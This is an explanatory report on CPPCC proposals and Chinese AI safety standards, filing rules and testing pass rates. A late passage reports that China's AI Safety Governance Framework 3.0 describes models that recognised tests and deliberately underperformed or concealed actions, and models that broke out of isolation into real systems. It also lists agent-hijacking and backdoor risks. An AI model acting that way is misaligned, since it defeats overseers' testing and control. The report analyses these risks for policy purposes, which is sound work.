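# Proposals in China's political advisory body (CPPCC) for AI safety standards, testing and certification

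## What a CPPCC proposal is and how China already checked AI systems

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's national political advisory body. Its members meet in Beijing every March alongside the national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and the press calls these meetings the Two Sessions. The CPPCC cannot pass laws, but its members can file written proposals (*ti'an*), which a government or Party body must answer. Some of these proposals concern AI safety, in particular what standards large AI models should meet and who should check that they do.

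The CPPCC proposals would add to China's existing checks on AI systems. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its safety and register it with the internet regulator. Understanding a call for "testing" or "certification" therefore requires knowing what it would add to these rules. The terms can also confuse English speakers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (preventing the system from doing harm) and security (preventing people from attacking the system or using it against the state or the public). The official "safety assessment" of chatbots also includes much that English speakers would call content control.

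### Who sits in the CPPCC, and how it differs from the legislature

More than 2,000 members attended the 2024 session, Fujian Daily (2024) reported. They come from the Communist Party, the smaller parties that accept its leadership, mass organisations, ethnic minorities, Hong Kong and Macao, and a range of professions. Under the CPPCC National Committee's *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC)* (2018), the leadership of the outgoing committee approves the candidates and the Standing Committee then settles the list by consultation, so no electorate chooses the members. The charter, amended in 2023, lists "democratic oversight" among the body's functions, but this means comments, criticisms and suggestions. The charter's first working principle is to uphold the Party's leadership.

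The most interesting members for AI policy are those who aren't career officials. In *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the March 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nancy Yu found technology executives and professors among those speaking on AI, including the heads of two internet-security companies, Qihoo 360 and Qi An Xin. They know the technology well, but some also sell the kind of service they recommend, as Yu points out in one case.

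The NPC, by contrast, passes laws. CPPCC members sit in on its session and discuss its documents but cannot vote, as CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) explains. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, mentions that the CPPCC is often compared to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison overstates the CPPCC's power, since the Lords can amend and delay bills.

An individual NPC deputy with an idea, though, has less of an advantage over a CPPCC member than the constitution suggests. NPC deputies can introduce a bill if thirty of them sign it, but few such bills become law in their own right. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) describes the response to one that called for an AI law. The responsible committee promised to study the subject and to urge government agencies to speed up their drafting, so that the law might enter a yearly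 legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe". A CPPCC member could hope for much the same answer. English-language coverage tends to call everything from the Two Sessions a "proposal", but suggestions from NPC deputies, such as Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi and Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, go through a separate channel.

### The path of one proposal

A CPPCC member who wants an independent laboratory to test every public chatbot before launch can file a proposal alone or with co-signers. According to the CPPCC National Committee, proposals can also come from a group of members during the annual session, a party or mass organisation that belongs to the CPPCC, or one of the CPPCC's special committees. Individual members, alone or jointly, file about nine in ten of the proposals that go forward.

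The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's regulations on proposal work, *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), give the clearest step-by-step account of what happens next. They build on the national regulations, which the National Committee revised in August 2025, so details such as deadlines may differ for national proposals. In Guizhou, a proposal must deal with only one matter and contain facts, analysis and a concrete suggestion. A proposals committee reviews it and can refuse it on any of thirteen grounds, which cover academic discussion, vague appeals, problems that have already been solved and promotion of a specific product, among others. The rule against promoting products would stop a security company's chairman from recommending his own testing software, but not from recommending that the state require that kind of testing.

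People's Daily's *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026), the official report on the proposals of the March 2026 session, gives an idea of how strict the review is nationally. Members and organisations submitted 5,865 proposals by the deadline, 8 p.m. on 5 March. The committee accepted 5,005, merged 451 into others on the same subject and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions", so about 7% lost the status of a proposal. Late submissions go through the same review outside the session.

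Next the committee has to find an addressee. This happens after the session closes; on 30 March 2026, according to the CPPCC National Committee (2026), the Politburo member Shi Taifeng addressed a meeting in Beijing on the handling of that year's batch. For the chatbot proposal there are at least three candidates:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public generative AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission.
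- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy for the sector and does AI standards work of its own.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees the national system of standards and the bodies that issue certificates.

Under the Guizhou rules, the committee names a lead body, which collects the other bodies' views and writes one reply. The choice of lead probably matters a good deal, because the CAC would likely focus first on harmful content and MIIT on the cost to industry. Split assignments have evidently been inconvenient, since the CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) describes a push to merge similar proposals so that fewer of them go to several bodies at once.

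The lead body must send the member a written reply. In Guizhou, the head of the body must approve the reply, which carries the official seal and must explain any refusal. Officials are also supposed to talk to the member while they work on it. If the member objects to the answer, the proposals committee will suggest that the body look at the matter again. This is the last step in the procedure, and it may produce a fuller explanation or a new reply.

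A CPPCC proposal does not oblige anyone to draft a standard, spend money or change a rule. The CPPCC regularly announces that 99.9% of proposals have been "handled", as it did for the 5,061 it accepted in 2025, but this means only that they received a reply. CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals in 2025* (2026) gives a better indication of influence. Central government departments dealt with 4,868 CPPCC proposals and 8,754 suggestions from NPC deputies that year, adopted more than 4,900 suggestions from the two groups together, and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures. These figures don't give an adoption rate for CPPCC proposals, because one proposal can contain several suggestions and the briefing gave no separate figure for the CPPCC. They also don't show that adopted suggestions caused the policies, since departments may have been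 planning them anyway.

Official descriptions of how proposals were used also vary. According to the 2026 report on the previous year's work, printed in People's Daily, departments "absorbed" proposals on school bullying when they revised a law, while proposals on integrating AI into the economy provided only "important reference" for developing new industries.

Outsiders rarely see the text of a proposal. The CPPCC published more than 2,000 excerpts in 2025, so Yu's 2024 statement that the texts were not public is a little too strong as a general claim. For AI proposals, though, the usual source is still a press interview, often given before the session opened. A member who describes a planned proposal to a journalist may not have filed it yet. The committee may later merge or downgrade it, and the reply, if it is published at all, comes months later.

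### A standard, a test, a certificate and a filing

The debate over AI safety in China often runs four things together, and a single imaginary chatbot is enough to pull them apart.

A standard is a written requirement. For example, it might require a chatbot to refuse at least nine in ten requests for help with a crime, and describe how to pick the requests. This gives the developer a target but doesn't show whether any particular chatbot meets it.

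A test supplies that information. For example, a tester might send the chatbot 1,000 such requests and count 930 refusals. The result applies only to that version of the system and that set of questions, and a retrained model may score differently. Without a standard, there is also no agreed pass mark. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, has tested AI systems since 2018 as a third party, meaning neither developer nor user. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do the work of an AI safety institute, describes CAICT's testing platform and suggests that one reason companies take part is that a good score helps them win customers. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body of companies and universities that issues voluntary commitments and assessments.

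A certificate is a formal statement by an authorized body that the chatbot meets the standard. A hospital or bank that wants to buy the chatbot can rely on the certificate without understanding the test. The certificate normally covers a stated version and period, and the certifier can withdraw it. Certification doesn't make the chatbot any safer than the underlying standard and test would, so a certificate against a weak standard gives only weak assurance.

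A company files by registering its chatbot with the regulator, the CAC, and submitting a safety assessment before the service opens to the public. The CAC learns who runs the chatbot and what the company has checked, and officials can ask questions or delay the launch. But a completed filing does not mean the CAC has found the chatbot safe in general, and it is more useful to the regulator than to the buyer.

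Any of the four can exist without the others. The member in the example above asked for an independent test, which the CAC could grant by changing what it accepts with a filing, without anyone issuing a certificate. Certification would require SAMR's involvement and, before that, agreement on a standard precise enough to certify against.

### How much force a Chinese standard has

The 2017 version of China's Standardization Law sorts standards into ranks with very different legal effects. Local governments and individual companies can also write standards, but the ranks in the table are the ones that matter for AI safety. The last row falls outside the law's scheme.

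| Rank | Who issues it | Does a company have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | The State Council, or a body that it authorises | Yes. Nobody may sell a product or provide a service that falls short |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration, under SAMR | No, unless a law, a regulator or a contract calls for it |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT, for its own sector | No, with the same exceptions |
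| Association standard | An association or industry alliance | Only if it has agreed to |
| Technical document | A technical committee, such as TC260 | No |

The National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260) drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. Its work shows how a document at the bottom of the table can end up governing an industry.

The process starts with a binding rule that obliges a company to assess its chatbot but does not fix how many questions to ask or what share of the answers must be acceptable. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, that supplied these numbers. AI Safety in China expected at the time that companies would use it for the assessment. No law required them to, but officials need something to measure an assessment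 against, and following the document is easier than persuading them that another method is just as good. In 2025 the requirements became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, which gave them more authority but left them formally voluntary.

A legislature or ministry can also cite a recommended standard in a binding rule, and companies covered by the rule then have to comply. A looser approach is for a regulator to rely on the standard when it reviews companies' filings. Officials can then tighten the requirements by revising a technical text, without a new law, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But this approach gives companies no reason to follow the standard if they never need to file.

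### What the 2023 rules already required

The binding rule here is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The quoted phrase comes from earlier internet regulation and is broad enough to cover an ordinary public chatbot.

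So the chatbot in the example could not lawfully open to the public without some kind of test, but TC260's 2024 document let the provider choose whether a third-party organisation or its own staff ran it. The test was also fairly narrow. AI Safety in China judged that the document, like most Chinese AI regulation up to then, mainly served social stability and content moderation. The document's list of risks did also include discrimination, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as psychological counselling.

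The measures are also limited to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house does not have to submit an assessment to the CAC under these rules.

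## What CPPCC members have proposed

The 2023 measures don't cover companies that run a model only for their own use. Many companies began doing this in early 2025, after the start-up DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download and install on their own servers. Qi Xiangdong, a CPPCC member and the chairman of Qi An Xin, told the Financial Associated Press newswire that nearly 90% of the servers with these private copies had no security measures.

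Qi wanted the government to make some protection compulsory. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the rival security company 360, had asked for national safety standards a year earlier, but in 2025 he put more weight on giving developers room to make mistakes. Other members disagreed about whether China should start with a law.

### Qi Xiangdong: compulsory requirements, voluntary checks

In Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025), published on the day the session opened, Qi mainly asks for "mandatory compliance requirements for network data security of large language models". Ouyang (2025), in *AI advance prompting security safeguards*, adds that policymakers would issue documents setting out these requirements so that companies know what to do. On inspection, Qi asks only that the authorities encourage companies to examine their network and data security regularly. These "health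 checks", as Ouyang calls them, would be voluntary, and neither article names anyone who would carry them out.

Qi told Fu that the risks fall into three groups. The first involves the model and the systems around it. An open-source model may contain a coding flaw or a backdoor, an insider may poison the training data, and a weak password may expose a whole database. Qi said his own team had found a serious hole in DeepSeek that exposed private data and access keys, though DeepSeek patched it quickly. The second group is criminal use of AI, such as faking a face or a voice for fraud. The third is attacks on models that help run a factory or a city, where one failure could set off others.

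Compulsory requirements would suit the first group best, because passwords and database settings are ordinary IT security that an inspector can check. The requirements would do much less about fraudsters, who are unlikely to comply. Qi also didn't ask for tests of whether a model gives dangerous answers, so the *anquan* he wanted to enforce was almost entirely security rather than safety.

A year later, in an interview with Lu Mengqi (2026), *为AI预设“安全护栏”非常有必要*, Qi said that balancing innovation and security requires clear "compliance red lines", firmer responsibility for the companies in charge, and tighter control of permissions and content. Much of the interview is about robots, which an attacker can tamper with at close range as well as online. Qi gave no example of a red line and did not repeat the call for mandatory requirements. He may have softened his position, or he may have been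 answering a different question.

### Zhou Hongyi: from a compulsory test to room for error

Zhou made his firmest request in March 2022, when he proposed a "collision test" in digital space for internet-connected vehicles, China Daily reported. Every smart vehicle sold in China would have to take the test before going on sale, so that customers would have "a basic understanding of the capacity of cars to resist digital attacks". The summary mentions no pass mark, so a car with a poor result might still go on sale.

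Two years later he made a similar but more softly worded proposal for large models. According to a summary published on 5 March 2024 by China Electronics News, a trade newspaper, he proposed that the state develop a system of safety standards for general-purpose large models and "promote" (*tuidong*) safety evaluations of those models and their connection to security services. This is the clearest known request by a CPPCC member for a national AI safety standard system. China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) gives a shorter version, in which the standards and evaluations would keep people from misusing or exploiting the models. Neither version would require a model to be evaluated before its launch.

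He argued that companies that build models don't know enough about content security, data security, ethics or network security, while most security companies can't do serious work on large models. As a result, he said, safety had become the industry's weak link. He also warned of deepfake fraud and of AI being used as a weapon against a country's political and security systems. In another interview, which 360's own online forum reposted, he said China should take model safety seriously early on to avoid restrictions in future international competition.

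Some of what Zhou wanted was already under way. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a draft plan for AI standards, had been open for public comment in January. TC260's technical document on chatbot safety is dated 29 February, less than a week before the newspaper summary, according to AGORA's database entry *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In January and February 2025, TC260 sought comments on a draft "AI Security Standards System", according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The draft's name is close to Zhou's wording. However, TC260 presented the draft as support for the AI Safety Governance Framework, the non-binding national guidance on AI risks, and its later date is not evidence that Zhou influenced it.

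In March 2025 Zhou addressed hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things with confidence. According to the summary in China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), he argued that regulators should be flexible and moderately tolerant of hallucinations, because forcing a model to be accurate restricts its creativity. He also argued that companies should get a chance to correct "general mistakes" themselves, because they would then innovate more boldly and more of them might repeat DeepSeek's success.

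This doesn't contradict his 2024 request. A regulator can tolerate an invented book title and still insist that a model resist hackers, and Zhou told reporters around the same time that large models need work on model, network and data security. The two positions conflict when a false answer does harm. An invented drug dose, for example, could count as a general mistake or a safety risk. TC260's document already treated unreliable answers in sensitive fields as a safety risk, but Zhou's summary includes no test for telling the two apart and no deadline for the correction.

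By 2026 his reported suggestions no longer included the standards. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reports that he called for using "AI to govern AI". He proposed that the state support companies with both security and AI capabilities, and that their automated security products be used in critical information infrastructure and the industrial internet.

### What Qi An Xin and 360 would gain

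Both men run companies that sell network security, so requiring more of it would bring them customers. They also share a background, since China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) credits Qi, too, with founding 360 before he set up Qi An Xin in 2014. But their requests would not all help their companies equally.

| Request | Likely benefit to the member's own company |
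|---|---|
| Qi, 2025: mandatory security requirements for large models | Considerable but shared, since customers could also go to competitors |
| Qi, 2025: regular "health checks" | Some, if companies hire outsiders to do them |
| Qi, 2025: a special fund for "AI plus security" | Direct, if the fund pays for projects with security companies |
| Zhou, 2022: compulsory digital test for cars | Depends on who runs the test |
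| Zhou, 2024: a national safety standard system | Small, unless 360 helps to write it |
| Zhou, 2024: connecting models to security services | Direct |
| Zhou, 2024 and 2026: state support for companies strong in both security and AI | Direct, since the description fits 360 |
| Zhou, 2025: tolerance for hallucinations | None for its security business, some for the large models that 360 also develops |

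The requests for money and preferential support are the hardest to defend. Zhou's 2024 proposal asks the state to post model safety as an open challenge and give "special support policies" to the companies that take it on. By his own account, few companies have the required combination of skills. Qi's fund, as Ouyang describes it, would pair leading companies in various sectors with cybersecurity firms to protect smart cities, energy and finance. In his 2026 interview, Qi went straight from the dangers of robots to Qi An Xin's penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, and the company's success in cutting its incident response time from days to minutes.

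The argument in these companies' defence is that they see the attacks first. According to Global Times, Qi An Xin's laboratory XLab reported on 29 January 2025 that attackers had been targeting DeepSeek on a growing scale since the start of the month. People who do this work also tend to become involved in standards. Four Qi An Xin employees are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on AI standards worldwide, *全球人工智能标准发展报告*. Zhou became a chair of the conference's AI committee in November 2024, the only entrepreneur to do so, according to Ren and Yang (2024) in *360集团创始人周鸿祎*. The committee's work includes AI standards. This involvement also gives both companies a say in the rules that they would later help customers to meet.

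Their expertise is a good reason to believe them about the danger, but a weaker reason to accept their remedy. The 90% figure, for example, comes from Qi himself, and Fu's article doesn't explain how he arrived at it or what counts as a security measure. A regulator could check it with its own survey before writing a rule. The general worry has backing from people with no security products to sell, such as the lawyer Zhang Yi, who warned in 2025 that hacked AI systems could endanger personal information, public order and national security. The published accounts contain no such backing for the special fund or the preferential support.

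### Three members on whether to start with a law

Zhang, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, said in China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025) that it is "essential" to regulate AI applications well through legislation. He listed the problems as discriminatory decisions by algorithms, privacy violations and weak data security. He also wanted the country to prioritize an AI security framework. His remarks to the newspaper do not specify what the law would require of a model's developer.

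Lü Hongbing, a partner at Grandall Law Firm, agreed that AI needs binding rules but did not want to wait for a law. He argued that lawmaking is difficult and slow while AI moves fast, so the government should use administrative regulations, starting with the matters that worry the public most. The State Council issues such regulations without a vote in the NPC, and they are binding on companies. The NPC's noncommittal answer to the deputies who introduced a bill for an AI law supports his point about speed. But regulations that address one public worry at a time could leave gaps that a general law would be better able to close.

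Like Zhang, Tsinghua University professor Li Jinghong wanted legislation, but his aim was to promote AI. He planned to propose an "AI Promotion Law", according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025), which also reports Lü's plan. Li thought that public alarm about self-driving taxis and lost jobs, along with illegal abuse of AI, was holding the technology back. His law would concentrate on application, inclusive services, innovation, talent, employment protection and international cooperation. Safety testing is not among these priorities. Both Li and Lü were describing plans before the session opened.

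### Self-regulation, third parties and certificates

Calls for AI safety are common at the Two Sessions, but requests for a specific way to check it are much rarer. Some requests that look relevant are about something else.

Wang Jing, a CPPCC member and chief executive of the technology company Newland, came closest to asking for industry self-regulation. She told Lu in March 2026 that China lacks unified ethics standards for AI and that companies without clear guidance either don't dare to use the technology or use it carelessly. She wanted one set of ethical rules covering research, design, use and later updates. Industry associations would guide their members' self-discipline, but regulators would still write rules and supervise. She also asked for public platforms offering ethics review, risk assessment and technical advice. Such a platform could become a third-party assessor, though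 she did not say it should be independent of developers or that anyone would have to use it.

Provincial conferences have their own proposals, and Shaanxi, in north-western China, published two useful batches in 2026. The May batch consists of written statements to a consultation on AI in industry, which are not filed proposals. The most detailed comes from the provincial committee of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the small parties in the CPPCC. It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf:

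- Agents would run with the fewest permissions they need, and developers would have to switch off high-risk permissions by default.
- Testers would examine open-source agents for backdoors, malicious code and data leaks.
- The province would keep a register of plug-ins (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) and a whitelist of approved ones.
- Developers would disclose vulnerabilities and recall faulty agents, and injured users could get small payments in advance.

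The party committee asked for "special" security testing without saying who would do it. In the same batch, a Xi'an unit of iFlytek asked for a public platform for "testing and certification". This is the only one of these requests to mention AI certification, and it would not make certification compulsory. iFlytek builds AI models itself, so it would presumably use the platform, and a certificate could help it sell its models.

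The June batch is a digest of proposals. Gao Cailing, a member of the provincial CPPCC, proposed that Shaanxi build a platform to detect deepfakes and trace false information, and write a guide for reviewing AI data security with graded risk levels. Another member, Bao Feng, proposed a provincial association to serve as an ethics review committee, along with algorithm registration and impact assessments. He also wanted any AI advice to the public to come with a plain explanation and a button to request human review. The provincial committee of the China Zhi Gong Party, another of the small parties, proposed that "third-party professional institutions" measure how much AI had improved a company's results, so that the government could decide on subsidies.

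The CPPCC has not published all of its proposals, so it is unclear whether any party's national leadership has submitted one for safety certification or third-party testing. The same is true of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business, of which Qi is a vice chairman.

### What officials have answered

There is no known reply from the CAC, MIIT or SAMR to any of these national requests, but departments do not publish every reply, so officials may have responded. Qi told China Daily in 2025 that some of his suggestions had received "positive feedback" from government departments, but he did not say which ones or what the departments then did.

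Local replies on other subjects give some idea of how officials might respond to proposals on AI. In 2024 four members of Shanghai's CPPCC asked for mandatory local safety standards for lithium batteries and for certification of the devices that protect them. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市政协十四届二次会议第1213号提案的答复* (2024), the reply from the city's market regulator, turns down the first request because local standards legally can only be recommended, not mandatory, and cannot cover products or methods of testing them. It advises the members to take the idea to the national authorities. On certification, it explains that SAMR decides what the certification system covers and had not yet included these devices. The reply is still officially marked "resolved or adopted", which may refer to the members' smaller request for a joint discussion with experts.

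Another common answer is that the work has already begun. A party committee in Shanghai asked the city to improve its capacity to write technical standards. Shanghai had already led work on 1,446 national standards in about three years, and had led or joined work on 126 in leading industries such as chips, AI and biomedicine, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市政协十四届三次会议第0129号提案的答复* (2025). These figures don't show how many of the standards concern AI or AI safety.

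Officials in Shanghai's Pudong district were more welcoming to a proposal on generative AI from the local business federation. They praised its suggestions, including one on building a regulatory system, and marked the proposal "resolved or adopted". But 上海市浦东新区科技和经济委员会's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第057号提案的答复* (2025) begins its practical answer with industrial policy and funding, and the district's reply to the federation's proposal on large models begins with computing power. This emphasis is unsurprising, since the federation had asked mainly for help in developing the industry.

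The battery case matters most for AI safety because the limits that the Shanghai regulator described apply to every province. Shaanxi could publish Gao's guide or set up a testing platform on its own, but it could not issue a mandatory safety standard for large models or add them to the national certification system. A member who wants either of the last two has to persuade the central government.

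## Should AI safety standards be binding?

The central government could make a safety standard for large models mandatory, and Qi asked for roughly that in 2025. So far it has mostly chosen not to. China's main safety standard for chatbots is recommended, though it still matters because companies have to file with the CAC. China's general guidance on AI risks has no legal force.

### The arguments on each side

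Competition is the best reason to make a standard mandatory. If one company spends three weeks testing a model before release and its rival doesn't, the careful company falls three weeks behind. A binding standard imposes the same delay on both. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated TC260's requirements for chatbots. In its introduction to the current version, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the industry.

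A mandatory standard also specifies what a company must do, so a regulator can act on a breach without first arguing about what "safe" means. It could apply even to companies that never file with the CAC, such as those running the private copies of DeepSeek that worried Qi.

The main argument against binding standards is that they take too long to develop. TC260 published its first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, on 11 October 2023 and finished the technical document in under five months. Turning that document into a national standard took much longer, even though the standard was only recommended. A draft, which CSET translated as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, was ready in May 2024, but the final version did not take effect until 1 November 2025. In those eighteen months,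 DeepSeek changed how Chinese companies used AI.

Compliance is also a heavier burden for small companies, because a start-up with ten engineers has to do about as much work as Alibaba. TC260's method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords updated weekly, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions updated monthly, and people to check thousands of items by hand.

Finally, a binding standard needs a test good enough to justify keeping a product off the market. TC260's numbers indicate whether China has one.

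### What TC260 requires of a chatbot

The requirements cover the training data, the model, and precautions for the service, such as a channel for complaints. They are based on a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.

A company first samples each data source and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collecting the data, it samples again, filters everything, and checks the result. Finally, it tests the chatbot's answers and checks whether the chatbot refuses the right questions.

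| | Technical document, February 2024 | GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items, 96% acceptable | The same, but for each mode (text, images, audio, video) |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data, 98% acceptable | The same, for each mode |
| Answers | At least 1,000 questions, 90% acceptable | The same |
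| Questions the chatbot should refuse | Refuses at least 95% of 300 or more | The same |
| Questions it should answer | Refuses at most 5% of 300 or more | The same |
| Status of these figures | All in the requirements | The 90% is in the main text, the others only in a reference appendix |
| If the company misses a requirement | It explains why, or shows that another measure works as well | "Non-compliant", except on a few optional items |

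The higher rank did not bring higher pass marks, and most of the figures are now in an appendix that companies may treat as guidance. The method became stricter in one respect, because a company can no longer excuse a failure by explaining it within the assessment.

The 2024 document, in CSET's translation, included instructions for providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of this. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage. TC260 now deals with these dangers mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no pass marks.

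### What a pass rate can and can't show

If a company checks 4,000 pieces of training text by hand and finds illegal or harmful content in 160, the text passes, because at least 96% must be acceptable. If the company then asks its chatbot 1,000 questions and 100 of the answers contain one of the 31 risks, the chatbot also passes, because the minimum for answers is 90%. These limits are the same in the 2024 document and the current standard.

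Both results come from samples. If the samples are random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the sample size:

- Training data: 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.
- Answers: 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

A chatbot that scores 90% on 1,000 questions could have a true rate from about 88% to 92%. A chatbot with a true rate of 89%, which ought to fail, would pass about one time in six, while one at 91% would fail about one time in eight. A company that fails can draw another 1,000 questions, and neither text limits the number of attempts.

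This error is tolerable, and a larger sample would shrink it but would not help with the choice of questions. The formula is meant for a random sample of everything risky that users might ask, but the company (or a tester it hires) builds the question bank. TC260 limits gaming by requiring at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

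Even with those minimums, a chatbot could pass while failing every question on terrorism and extremism. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on that topic, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A chatbot that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. With the smallest permitted bank, about 12 of the 300 questions would concern terrorism, and a chatbot that answered those 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%.

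The average also gives every failure the same weight, so a slur against people from another province and working instructions for making a nerve agent each count as one of the 100 permitted failures.

Tests can miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one risky question in 1,000, a test of 1,000 such questions has a 37% chance of finding no dangerous answers (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If users asked it a million such questions, it would give about a thousand dangerous answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions and get no dangerous answers.

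The obvious remedy is a separate test for the worst outcomes, with a much lower limit on failures. Chinese testers have started to build the test itself. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI safety benchmark in February 2026. Until such tests are reliable, a 90% average is a poor basis for deciding whether a model may go on sale. It works better as part of a filing, where an official can ask to see which hundred answers failed.

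### The Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers a much wider range of risks than the chatbot standard. It divides them into inherent risks, which come from the technology, including its models, data and computing systems, and application risks, which come from its use. Application risks include cyberattacks, crime, discrimination and AI that escapes human control.

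The framework then pairs the risks with countermeasures. To reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction, for example, developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training and trace who ends up using the system. The government should grade AI systems by risk, set up a testing system to match, and register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. The register would cover powerful models that a laboratory keeps in-house, which the 2023 measures don't cover, but the framework can't create it because it is a guidance document.

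Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the quick revision to AI agents, small open-source models that almost anyone could run, and progress on brain-computer interfaces. According to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the new version added "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. Some of this was existing material reorganized, since version 1.0 had already listed social disruption and loss of control under application risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

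TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and one of its own technical centres helped with the drafting, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives agents their own group of risks:

- An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand the task, or an attacker may redirect it to a different goal.
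- The tools and plug-ins it calls may be malicious or return false data.
- Its stored memory may leak or become corrupted, which then distorts later decisions.

Version 3.0 of the framework warns that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that the developer can't repair every copy already in circulation. It is almost as critical of closed models, because they are hard for outsiders to audit. In a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a presenter said the framework also draws "red lines" by specifying prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models.

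"Supply chain" covers two rather different problems. One is ordinary security threats, such as a backdoor in a software library or plug-in. The other is that foreign governments might use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. A mandatory standard could require companies to deal with such security threats, but it could do little about export controls except perhaps require companies to keep alternatives.

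Version 3.0 also gives strong reason not to rely on test scores. It describes models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, and others that broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems to improve their results. If a model behaves differently under test, it could meet a mandatory pass mark and still be unsafe. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC technical centre that worked on the framework, acknowledged more basic gaps. He said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. Qi cited the first two, among other dangers, when he asked for mandatory requirements.

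Version 3.0 isn't mandatory, but Wen called it a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee companies. This gives companies some reason to follow it, but it has fewer of the benefits of a binding rule, because a company can't be sure which parts an official will apply or whether the official will apply them to its rivals.

### Where China has made rules binding

China has one mandatory AI standard, GB 45438, which has been in force since September 2025 and sets out how companies must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Labelling suits a mandatory standard because an inspector can see whether the label is there. For the same reason, some of the security measures in GB/T 45654 would be good candidates, such as separating the computers that train a model from those that run it, but the 90% pass rate would not be.

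The legislature has moved more cautiously. In October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, according to AI Safety in China. These are tasks for the government rather than tests that developers must pass, though they give regulators a firmer basis for writing such tests. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan are similarly general, calling for better laws, application rules and ethical guidelines on AI.

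Meanwhile, the standards bodies have expanded. MIIT finished its guidelines for AI standards in mid-2024, with a target of at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and set up its own AI standards committee that December. TC260 has created a working group for AI safety. It has also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 security threats and measures against them, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

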